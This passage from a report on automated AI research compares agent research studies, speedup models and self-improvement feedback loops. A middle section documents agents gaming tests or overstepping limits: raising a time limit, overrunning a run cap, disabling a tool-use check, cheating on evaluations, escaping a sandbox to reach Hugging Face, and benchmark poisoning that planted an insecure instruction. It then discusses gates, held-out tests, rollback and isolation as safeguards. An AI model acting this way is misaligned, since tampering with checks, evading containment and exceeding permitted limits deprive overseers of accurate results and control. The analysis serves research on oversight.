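The study did not test human researchers under the same six-day limit. The original papers took months, so the study compares the agents' work with the standard of a finished conference paper, not with what a person could do in six days. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not report that they had found nothing useful, which may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards its sweeping negative claim.

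The reviewers were coauthors of the evaluation, had already chosen their own answers to the questions, and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. These biases could affect the scores, but they are unlikely to explain the hand-picked data or the unused budget.

To check whether the result depended on one model and framework, the researchers repeated the TabPFN task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its own Codex framework. This agent had the opposite budget problem. It spent most of its $3,000 on trying different hypotheses, ran through the full budget in just over two days, and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing when it began to scale up its chosen solution. It improved on the first run by finding a real dataset in which the data had shifted, but its experiments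 were too small and it made no novel contribution. This makes it less likely that a fault specific to OpenClaw explains the result, though the run covered only one of the two questions. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.

### Ten failures with benchmarks

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports much better results with the same language model, Claude Opus 4.8. In this project from Anthropic and UC Berkeley, agents tried to train undesirable behaviour out of small language models. The researchers picked ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and obeying harmful instructions hidden in a document.

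Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared literature survey, chose a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate evaluator then scored the model, and all five agents could see the result and the code.

The objective combined three to five benchmarks for the failure in question. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed:

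fraction closed = (new score − original score)/(1 − original score)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.7 closes a quarter of the gap to 1.0. The agents maximized the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed, which heavily penalizes uneven progress. For example, fractions of 0.9, 0.6 and 0 have the same ordinary average as three fractions of 0.5, but their geometric mean is 0 instead of 0.5. The evaluator also rejected any method that significantly reduced general knowledge, mathematical ability or the ability to follow instructions.

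The agents reduced all ten failures, and for each one, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark. The researchers then chose among the leading methods by their held-out scores for further testing. The chosen methods still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also did better than the untrained models in almost all the tests with Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through adversarial conversations. However, the reductions could be partial. In two reference runs on sycophancy, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

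The study also tested whether the agents needed human direction. The researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people with AI safety experience, who each had up to eight hours, and implemented the ideas as written. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the ideas covered, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, whereas the agents' best result came from roughly 150 scored methods.

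Researchers started 30 new runs from human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well. Agents given a human idea had to try it first but could later abandon it, and both groups had read the same literature. The experiment shows only that a human starting point added little when agents could test many alternatives, not that human ideas are useless to agents in general.

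Without guidance, the agents converged on familiar methods. In the sycophancy runs, 98% of proposals used versions of one technique, which trains the target model on its own non-sycophantic answers. But the agents could change methods when another scored better. For jailbreaks and failure to admit uncertainty, they moved from ordinary fine-tuning to training on pairs of better and worse answers.

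Another trial was closer to self-improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent had optimized against this type of audit, so the score is weaker evidence of better behaviour than the held-out results for the small models. People had chosen the failures, and the agent could change only the training data.

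### Objective, feedback or judgement?

The two studies differ in so many ways that nobody can attribute the gap in results to one cause:

| | Shadow evaluations | Alignment researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Task | Answer an open question in a paper | Reduce a named failure in a small model |
| What guided revisions | Written reviews of drafts | Benchmark scores for each method |
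| Working arrangement | One lead agent with subagents | Five agents sharing results |
| Time | Six days | Up to 48 hours |
| Final test | Judgement of the original authors | Held-out benchmark and audits |

The objective clearly affects what agents achieve. In the alignment study, people had already turned each vague concern into a set of measurements. When the agents optimized a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not generalize. In the shadow evaluations, the agents had to choose the measurements themselves, and chose poor ones.

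Feedback matters separately from the clarity of the goal, because two tasks can have equally clear goals but very different waits for feedback. An alignment agent learned within about half an hour of training whether a method beat the last one. A shadow agent received reviews only after it had drafted a paper, and the verdict was nearly always the same, so the agent couldn't tell from it whether one revision was better than another. A loop that tries 150 methods can also succeed when most of its choices are bad, as long as the evaluator recognizes the good ones.

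However, poor feedback can't fully explain the shadow results. The reviews identified serious faults while the agents still had time and money to fix them. A good researcher would have seen that a caveat could not fix a badly chosen dataset. The agents also rejected their own hypotheses after weak tests, before any reviewer saw the work. Both errors look like failures of judgement, although a better objective or faster feedback might have made them less damaging.

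Agents could be trained to optimize an AI reviewer's verdict, and Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable reviewer could speed up progress through reinforcement learning. But both papers in their study deserved rejection, so the results don't show whether the reviewer can tell good papers from bad ones or would reject everything. If the reviewer favored features unrelated to quality, agents optimizing its verdict could produce papers that have those features but don't answer the research question.

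*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a more dangerous outcome. Alignment research includes tasks with no clear test of success. Even without deliberate sabotage, agents could produce convincing work on these tasks with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then wrongly believe a new model was safe. Chen, Wen and Kirchner accept that their results may not extend to such work, since they chose failures that public benchmarks could already measure.

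The TabPFN question could help distinguish between the explanations. Researchers could give one group of agents a prepared collection of harmful and harmless data shifts, with a score for detecting the harmful ones, and give another group the original open question. Both groups would need the same model, time and budget. A third group could receive the collection but see its scores only once a day. If the first group succeeded and the third did not, fast feedback would be the likely cause. If all three failed, the cause would be something else, perhaps the agents' judgement or the question itself.

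### Who sets the direction in AI laboratories

AI companies have published some figures on how much research their systems do, but few on who decides what to research. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that OpenAI uses the term for a system that completes well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities. It hopes to have a more independent "automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

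OpenAI also reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. If an agent-workday were equivalent to a human one, people would be doing only 24% of the work, but the count also includes days that agents spend on dead ends.

OpenAI's breakdown by category shows that agent activity has increased in every type of research work since the start of the year, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. This is evidence of wider use, but an agent can help with planning without deciding which plan to follow. The article also reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. All these figures come from OpenAI's own measurements.

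Anthropic has compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites the company's report that Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. This result is more direct evidence of judgement than a count of agent-workdays, but it is also self-reported. Making a good decision within a project is easier than choosing which projects a laboratory should pursue, because the project's aim already provides a standard for judging the decision.

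In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at RAND, a policy research organization, looked for evidence across the industry. They found in October that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. This finding does not cover undisclosed systems. They also found that no company, from the AI laboratories to the main chip suppliers, systematically reports how much research it has automated, how much computing power goes to experiments directed by AI, or how much AI-generated ideas contribute to better models.

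*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes two readings of the same developments. Some observers see the beginning of recursive self-improvement, while others see ordinary software tools in a process that people still run. Figures on the amount of code or the number of agent tasks fit both readings. The most useful missing figure is the share of successful research directions that an AI system proposed and people would not otherwise have pursued.

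### If people must do a tenth of the work

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and people must do 10 days of that work, such as choosing the question and judging the results. Agents do the other 90 days' work 20 times faster, in 4.5 days. The project now takes 14.5 days, so it runs 6.9 times faster, not 20. If the agents worked instantly, the human part would still take 10 days and the speedup could never exceed 10. In general, if people do a share *h* of the original work and the rest runs *s* times faster,

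speedup = 1/[*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*]

Once agents are this fast, people's decisions take up most of the remaining time. In the example, their share of the project's duration grows from 10% to 69%. Making the agents another five times faster, or 100 times their original speed, would raise the overall speedup only from 6.9 to 9.2. Halving the time people take instead would raise it to about 10.

| Share that people must do | Overall speedup if the rest is 20 times faster | Ceiling with instant agents |
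|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.2 | 5 |
| 10% | 6.9 | 10 |
| 5% | 10.3 | 20 |
| 1% | 16.8 | 100 |

The calculation assumes that people and agents work in turn, that people get no faster and that the total amount of work stays the same. It also assumes that all of the agents' work speeds up equally, which is unlikely in AI research because an agent can write code faster but can't make a week-long training run finish in a few hours. If 30 of the agents' 90 days are experiments that run no faster, the project takes 43 days and the speedup is only 2.3.

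The speedup estimate also assumes that the agents' work is good enough to use. If an agent commits to a poor direction and people have to repeat the whole process, the two rounds take 29 days and the speedup falls from 6.9 to 3.4. Mistakes like those in the shadow evaluations would therefore matter even if people spent very little time on each project.

The human share of the work could shrink if agents learn to choose directions or help people choose faster. The alignment study gives some support for this, since agents did as well with their own starting ideas as with human ones. People still had to define the failures and pick the benchmarks, but they could do that once and then let the agents test many methods.

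Faster agents could also create more work for people if people had to check every proposal themselves. Across all the runs in the alignment study, the agents proposed 1,601 methods, far more than people could check by rerunning them. The researchers therefore required a short paper for each method and used AI monitors, which flagged 39 cases of cheating. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a lucky score.

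Laboratories could also reduce the human share by favouring questions that can be scored automatically. This would speed up the research they chose to do, but the 6.9 or 10 in the calculation would apply to a narrower set of projects and would not be evidence that open questions were being answered faster.

### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

Faster research does not by itself mean that progress will keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep increasing the rate of progress without more people, computing power or other outside inputs. Fully automating research would not guarantee this, because improvements may become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

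Their model follows a loop in which better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems add to the research effort, and more research produces better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

*a* × *b* × *c* > 1

The number *a* is the return to research, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so *a* is about 1. The number *c* measures how much the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, rises as algorithms become more efficient. They set *c* at 6.5, so a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index.

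The least certain number is *b*, the proportional increase in research effort from each extra point of capability. Given the other two values, *b* must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the present value, the researchers used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, the increase per point was ln(4)/16, or about 9%. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise nearly twelvefold.

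Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not currently self-sustaining, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, surveyed technical workers in early 2026 and found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give only 2% to 4% per point over the same range. Faster engineers also don't increase research effort proportionally, because research needs computing power too.

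But the threshold is uncertain too. One estimate the researchers list puts growth in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, *a* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to roughly 7%, below the 9% from Anthropic's survey. If research effort had also grown faster, the threshold would rise again. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so older estimates of research effort may well be too low. The result therefore depends on data only the laboratories have.

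A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress. The 9% estimate gives a product of about 0.56. If the three numbers stayed constant, algorithms would eventually improve about 2.3 times as fast as they would without the loop (1/(1 − 0.56)), given the same growth in people and computing power. The growth would still depend on those outside inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also think *b* is rising, because recent models have helped researchers far more than early ones did, so an average over 16 points may understate the effect of the latest point.

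In their model, progress can also speed up in some areas and then stall. Suppose training an AI system requires two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI research makes one of them 20 times more efficient. Training then needs 52.5% of the original computing power, which makes it 1.9 times more efficient, and it can't become more than twice as efficient until the other process improves. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and less with new architectures. The contrast between the alignment and shadow results fits this, though two studies are too few to confirm it.

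Even a strong improvement may take time to feed back into research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the whole development process, including the evaluation, training and deployment of successor systems, and treats the size of the feedback separately from its delay. Part of an improvement may be lost in these steps. An agent could find a better training method in two days, as the alignment agents did, but contribute nothing to the next round of research until a laboratory had tested the method at full scale and released a model trained with it.

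## Agents that changed their limits or scores without permission

Estimates of how much agents speed up research assume that the agents kept to the limits people set and that the tests still worked. In several documented cases, agents tried to give themselves more time or interfered with a check. Nobody had allowed them to do this. These cases therefore differ from the goal revision that advocates propose, which people would permit, though they can look like early examples of it.

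### Permission and purpose

A change to an objective, limit or test is authorized if the people running the loop agreed to it directly or gave the agent the power to make it. Organon, Huawei's self-revising agent, had permission to change most of its search method. On one geometry problem, it went 35 attempts without improving on its best result. Ahmed and colleagues report that progress resumed when the agent began basing the computing time for each follow-up attempt on the budget of the solution it was extending.

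People can also delegate approval to software. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that sets up new scored tasks. One task was to find the largest set of code words that do not conflict with one another. The agent found that the published record was 223 words, widened the test's score range to 208–228, checked the test on examples with known answers and installed the task. The approver listed in the approval record is the system's own kernel, or core program. This counts as permission if people gave the kernel that power, but the permission is weak because the same system proposed and approved the change.

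Reward hacking can happen without breaking any rule. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases in which AI systems surprised their builders. In one, a learned controller had to keep plasma stable in a tokamak, a fusion reactor that confines plasma with magnets. It succeeded by using coils meant for another purpose, which put the machine under heavy mechanical strain. The physicists were impressed but asked the team never to do it again. Nobody had told the controller to avoid those coils, because no engineer would have considered using them.

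A change is unauthorized if it alters a limit or a test that people meant to keep fixed. It doesn't always harm the research goal, since an agent that takes extra time without permission might still run a good experiment. An agent can also act within its permissions and fail to serve the goal, so whether it had permission and whether it served the goal are separate questions.

### The AI Scientist's time limit

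The AI Scientist, a 2024 system that generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers, could edit its own experiment code. Its developers limited each run of that code to two hours. When some experiments ran over, the system tried to raise the limit to four hours instead of making the code faster. In another run, it edited a script, which then kept relaunching itself until it crashed.

The developers, whose account appears in *AI Finds A Way*, call these attempts "sneaky" and say they happened occasionally. But the system was weak at coding, and it may have edited the limit simply because that line seemed most closely connected to the error. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an independent test, found that coding errors stopped five of the system's twelve ideas from running, and that it often cycled through flawed versions of the same code. One experiment was meant to compare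 four settings but used the same one every time.

*CodeScientist* (2025) describes another research system with a two-hour limit on each attempt. The container (the isolated environment that runs the code) stops any experiment that takes too long, and the agent is instructed to then use less data without changing the nature of the experiment. The AI Scientist could have shortened its experiments in the same way.

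Time limits often serve a purpose that the score doesn't measure. One machine can complete 84 two-hour experiments in a week, but only 42 four-hour ones. An agent judged on a single experiment benefits from running longer, and its score doesn't fall when other experiments lose machine time. Its result is also no longer comparable with results from two-hour runs.

More recently, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, exceeded a limit on its number of runs. In *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations* (2026), it tried to improve on the methods of eleven published papers. The prompt allowed up to 20 runs. In an experiment on graph data, the agent had not beaten the published baseline by the 20th run. Although it had already written a plan titled "Final Comprehensive Approach", it continued to 38 runs and eventually reported success with a different method.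 The study attributes the overrun to the agent putting performance ahead of the cap.

The extra runs make the reported success less convincing, because an agent that continues until it wins weakens the test even if it never changes the scoring code. If a method no better than the baseline had a 3% chance of beating it by luck on each run, the chance of at least one lucky win would be 46% in 20 runs and 69% in 38.

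### The Darwin Gödel Machine's altered check

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), the self-modifying coding system from 2025, is a clearer case because its instructions covered the change. Language models sometimes write that they have run a tool when they have not, and even invent its output. Zhang and colleagues used the DGM in a separate experiment to look for agents that did this less.

Each agent attempted three software tasks and could earn up to two points on each. It earned the first point if its logs contained no invented tool use, and could then earn the second by using tools every time it called the language model. The final score was the average over the three tasks.

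After 150 rounds, the best agent that had made honest progress scored 1.67, or five of the six available points. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage, but it had not solved the problem. It had altered something the check depended on, despite being told not to, so the check no longer detected invented tool use. Eurisko's H59 similarly gained points by taking credit for other heuristics' discoveries.

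A loop that kept only the highest-scoring agent would have chosen this agent over the honest one. The DGM is also more likely to select high-scoring agents as parents, so successful tampering can spread to later agents. The hacking occurred even though Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that it was more frequent when the code was not hidden.

This was one run of one agent built on a 2024 model, so it can't show how often current agents tamper with tests. It does show that a high score can be misleading even when the instructions forbid the change that produced it. False gains can also reach published results when a system doesn't explicitly break its instructions. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, describes an automated search for faster GPU kernels that reported speedups of 10 to 100 times. Some of these were bogus because the system had found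 a way to cheat the evaluation.

### Cheating and METR's time horizons

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what newer models can do. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested in its standard agent setup. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids.

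The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. A simplified example shows why they differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 40 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four that it may or may not have been able to solve honestly. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating attempts count as failures, 50% if METR discards them and 70% if they count as successes. The model's time horizon could therefore be below, equal to or above 40 hours.

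The lowest estimate, 11.3 hours, is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest, 270 hours, is nearly seven working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, the two estimates are about 18 months of progress apart.

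METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and would not make fully automated AI research possible. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Because of the cheating, METR relied more on OpenAI's own figures. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

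METR believes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect the cheating rate, so a high rate doesn't depend only on the model. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was overt and that OpenAI had reported incidents of its own, because this suggests that OpenAI would notice worse problems. But if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection.

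METR has published newer figures since June, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The paper's full title also includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### Same score, different conditions

In most of these cases, the agents kept the score or target that people had given them and changed the conditions around it. The AI Scientist still tried to finish its experiments, Claude Code still tried to beat the baseline, and the DGM's agent still earned points for avoiding invented tool use. None of them proposed a better measure and explained why it would serve the research goal. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded for METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents'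 behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the test's scorer worked.

These cases are therefore weak evidence about whether agents can choose better goals. METR's November update included a more direct test, in which models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff did not consider any of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. Designing an evaluation means deciding what to measure, which is also much of the work of revising an objective well. This is one organization's judgement, but it is consistent with the shadow evaluations, in which agents chose poor measures for their own research questions.

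The cases are stronger evidence about limits, because an agent relied on to respect a limit must do so on every run, so even rare violations matter. In the alignment study by Anthropic and UC Berkeley, monitors flagged about 2.4 cases of cheating per 100 methods, most of them mild. But if each experiment had an independent 2.4% chance of a violation, a loop of 100 experiments would have a 91% chance of at least one. If a violation raised a result's score, the loop would also be more likely to keep that result.

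Dharna and colleagues go further and write that a system will reach outside its intended boundaries if doing so achieves its goal. The researchers collected surprising cases, so their examples show that systems can do this, but not that they always will. For instance, the agents in the shadow evaluations showed no significant reward hacking.

A more capable agent may find more loopholes, but it may also have less reason to use them if doing the task properly earns a higher score. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that had to find a character called the Oracle in the game NetHack. It instead learned to make itself hallucinate, so that other creatures sometimes appeared as the Oracle, and it "succeeded" in 40% of attempts. Weaker search methods had never found this trick. In Minecraft, an agent from OpenAI learned to collect the reward for an item without making it. The fake items could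 not be used to make more valuable ones, so an agent that already knew how to make real items could earn more by playing properly.

Some of the researchers who documented these problems also favour looser objectives. Dharna and colleagues argue that better proxies may not be enough, because a system can exploit those too, and they draw on Lehman and Stanley's argument against fixed objectives. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the DGM's tasks evolve along with its agents, so that improvement isn't tied to a single objective. Both proposals involve authorized revision and might reduce the harm from a badly chosen score. They would not have solved the AI Scientist's problem, because an experiment that needs four hours exceeds a two-hour limit whatever the objective is.

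## Safeguards for loosening objectives and search spaces

If people allow a loop to revise its objective, someone has to decide whether each new objective is better than the old one. They can't decide this by comparing scores, because the revision changes what the scores measure.

### Why a new objective can't approve itself

If a loop adopted whichever objective gave its candidates the highest scores, it would choose a function that gives every candidate full marks. Milder revisions can also raise scores without improving any candidate. When the drug laboratory added drug-likeness to activity, the top score rose from 9 to 13 although nobody had made a new compound. The change was good only because the laboratory wanted a usable medicine, a reason from outside both scoring functions. The loop therefore needs at least one standard that the revision can't change, such as the old objective,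 a separate test or a person's judgement.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines idealized agents that can replace their own utility function and use their current one to evaluate the replacement. In one example, an agent earns rewards for playing chess and finds a bug that lets it install a utility function that always returns 1, the maximum. Each later step counts for a fraction γ of the one before, so a utility of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9.

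A "hedonistic" agent judges each future situation by the utility function it will have at the time. If honest chess earns an average of 0.6 per step, playing on is worth 6 and making the change is worth 10. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent can never do better than making the change. An "ignorant" agent doesn't foresee that a change would affect its later actions, so it is indifferent and may damage itself by accident. A "realistic" agent predicts how it would act after the change, but judges those actions by its current utility function. After the change it would have no reason to win, so it might earn only 0.1 per step by that function. The change would then be worth 1, compared with 6 for playing on, so the agent refuses it.

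They also prove that a realistic agent that starts out acting optimally will make only changes that leave it acting just as well by its original standard. The proof assumes the agent knows what each change would do. It also covers only the utility function, so the agent could still tamper with the chess program to make it report false wins. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent did something similar when it disabled the check for invented tool use.

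This protection makes mistakes hard to correct. If the designers specified the wrong utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to change it. Using an old proxy objective to judge revisions has the same drawback. Judged by activity alone, adding drug-likeness to the objective looks like a mistake, because it replaces compound A, which has an activity of 9, with compound B, which has an activity of 7. The standard used to judge a revision therefore has to be closer to the research goal than the old proxy is.

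### What an automatic gate can guarantee

Software can't always apply even the right standard correctly. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) analyse a gate, a program that accepts or rejects each proposed update. The gate is sound if it never accepts a false improvement and complete if it never rejects a real one. They prove that if candidates can be any program and run for any length of time, no gate that always reaches a decision can be both sound and complete.

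In the proof, a program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. The current program scores 0. The candidate runs the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate scores 0, so the gate has approved a program that is no better than the current one. If the gate rejects it, the candidate scores 1, so the gate has missed a real improvement. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in computability theory, guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

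Adding randomness doesn't help, because a slower program could simulate every sequence of coin flips and choose the more likely decision. Hiding the gate's code makes the bad candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists. The theorem also extends to a search program that only has to return one real improvement from a stream of proposals.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics is classical and that the result covers the worst case. The result doesn't show that a typical research agent would defeat a typical gate. A gate can still offer half of the guarantee by requiring a proof of every improvement, as the Gödel machine's does. Such a gate accepts only real improvements but misses infinitely many of them.

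Limits on time and the number of proposals make a weaker version of the guarantee possible. The gate runs each of a fixed number of candidates for at most *T* steps and returns the first that beats the current program. The trick in the proof no longer works because a candidate would have to run the whole gate inside itself. That takes more than *T* steps, so the candidate times out and scores 0.

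The weaker guarantee covers only the score within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise this score but lower the true score. With ten tasks, for example, the original program solves all ten, but too slowly to count, so its measured score is 0. Each update makes the program fast enough on one task but unable to solve another. After five updates, the measured score is 5, but the program can solve only five tasks. A gate that works perfectly accepts every update, even though no one has tampered with anything.

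A larger time limit would expose the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally evaluating with a bigger budget. Autoresearch has the same weakness because it judges designs by five-minute runs. *Auto-Research Arena* does this kind of check by retraining a discovery for an hour.

### Held-out tests

When a loop can revise its objective, neither the outer loop nor the inner one must have access to the held-out test. The test can then catch cases like one cited in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), where the score used to accept updates rose while correctness on an outside measure fell.

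The test becomes less reliable each time the loop receives its result. If the score has a standard error of 2 points and the loop submits 100 revisions that are no better than the current version, the highest-scoring one will typically look about 5 points better by chance. Even an "accept" or "reject" gives the loop some information about the test. A laboratory can reduce this problem by reserving a second test for final decisions.

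Passing more tests also proves little if the tests overlap. In Lu's example, an agent has to learn a hidden yes-or-no rule about the last three binary digits of a number. The agent asks a teacher about 3, 5 and 6, but the answer for 6 follows from the other two, so two rules that disagree about 1 still fit all three answers. Lu's protocol lets the agent rewrite the procedure that picks its questions, but a protected check between the agent and the teacher blocks any question whose answer is already implied.

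This guarantees that the agent finds the right rule, however it changes the procedure. But someone first has to supply a set of questions that separates all the possible rules, and Lu proves that no general method can always derive one from program code. Lu also tested a simpler approach, stopping once the learner's predictions no longer changed. When a tenth of the inputs came from the full range of cases and the rest from a common subset, the error rate was still above the 2% target in 193 of 600 trials.

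A fixed test can also miss failures that nobody anticipated. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a long-running model failed during internal use in ways the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. People therefore need to be able to revise the held-out test, even if the loop can't.

### Version records and rollback

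If the loop saves every version of its objective, people can score old and new candidates with the same version. In the drug laboratory, this would show that the score's jump from 9 to 13 came from a new scoring formula. The saved versions can't show which objective was better, and they are useful only if the agent can't alter them. Pu and colleagues warn that a loop that can edit its audit or rollback procedures may weaken human oversight of every later change.

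Rolling back the objective doesn't undo what the agents learned from it. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment on the hyperagent system in which Roesner and Kohno (2026) planted benchmark tasks that led the meta agent to add a standing instruction to skip certificate checks, which confirm that a website is genuine. Later agents inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless held-out tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. To repair this, someone would have to restore an agent from before the bad tasks or find and remove the instruction. Rollback also can't reverse what an agent has done outside the loop.

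### Restricted edits

People can also restrict the kinds of change an agent may propose. The drug laboratory might let it adjust weights and add tests from an approved list, but not delete a test or rewrite the scoring code. This would prevent the DGM's tampering, as long as the restriction has no loopholes. If the permitted changes are simple enough, a gate can also calculate each one's exact effect on the score.

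The restriction still allows bad edits. An agent that can't delete the drug-likeness test could set its weight to zero, which has the same effect. A minimum weight would prevent this, but someone has to think of it in advance. The hyperagents' designers were stricter and fixed the evaluation completely, which also prevented the agents from improving it.

### Isolation and resource limits

Isolation limits the damage when the other checks fail. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training in restricted environments on virtual machines, without live internet access, on a computing cluster that is itself cut off from the internet. OpenAI has its strongest models try to break out so it can find the gaps first.

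Safeguards still have gaps. In September 2026, a model in training exploited a faulty network setting to reach the internet, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed its records of the July attack on Hugging Face through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the replay itself and already knew what the attack looked like.

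Limits on time and computing power work best if the surrounding system enforces them, since the AI Scientist could edit a limit set in its own code. But neither these limits nor isolation would reveal a bad objective, because an agent can optimize the wrong proxy without leaving its container or exceeding its limits. Isolation is also harder for agents that do AI research. Sarma and colleagues point out that such agents have insider access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models, so an attacker who compromised one could subtly influence later AI systems.

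### Approving changes of goal and of proxy

People can't review every revision, but a project can require their approval only for changes to the goal. A new proxy can be tested against the goal it stands in for. The drug laboratory could check whether a new liver-damage score predicts the results for compounds it has already tested on liver cells, then let the loop adopt the score automatically if it does. No such test exists for a decision to pursue a patentable compound instead of a treatment, so a person responsible for the project should make that decision. The limits that Moser and colleagues prove apply to fully automatic gates, not to gates that consult a person.

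A series of small proxy changes can amount to a change of goal. If activity and drug-likeness start with equal weight and each revision moves 0.05 from drug-likeness to activity, compound B is still ranked first after four revisions. The fifth raises activity's weight to 0.75, and compound A, the poor medicine, ranks first. A reviewer who sees only the latest step might approve all five. It would be safer to compare each proposal with the last version a person approved and to ask for approval again once the difference is large enough.

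### SAHOO's drift index

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, measure drift from a fixed starting point in a loop that revises answers. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, answers a question, receives a prompt that points out faults and tries again, for up to 20 cycles. SAHOO compares each new answer with the first one and combines four kinds of difference into a Goal Drift Index:

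drift = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

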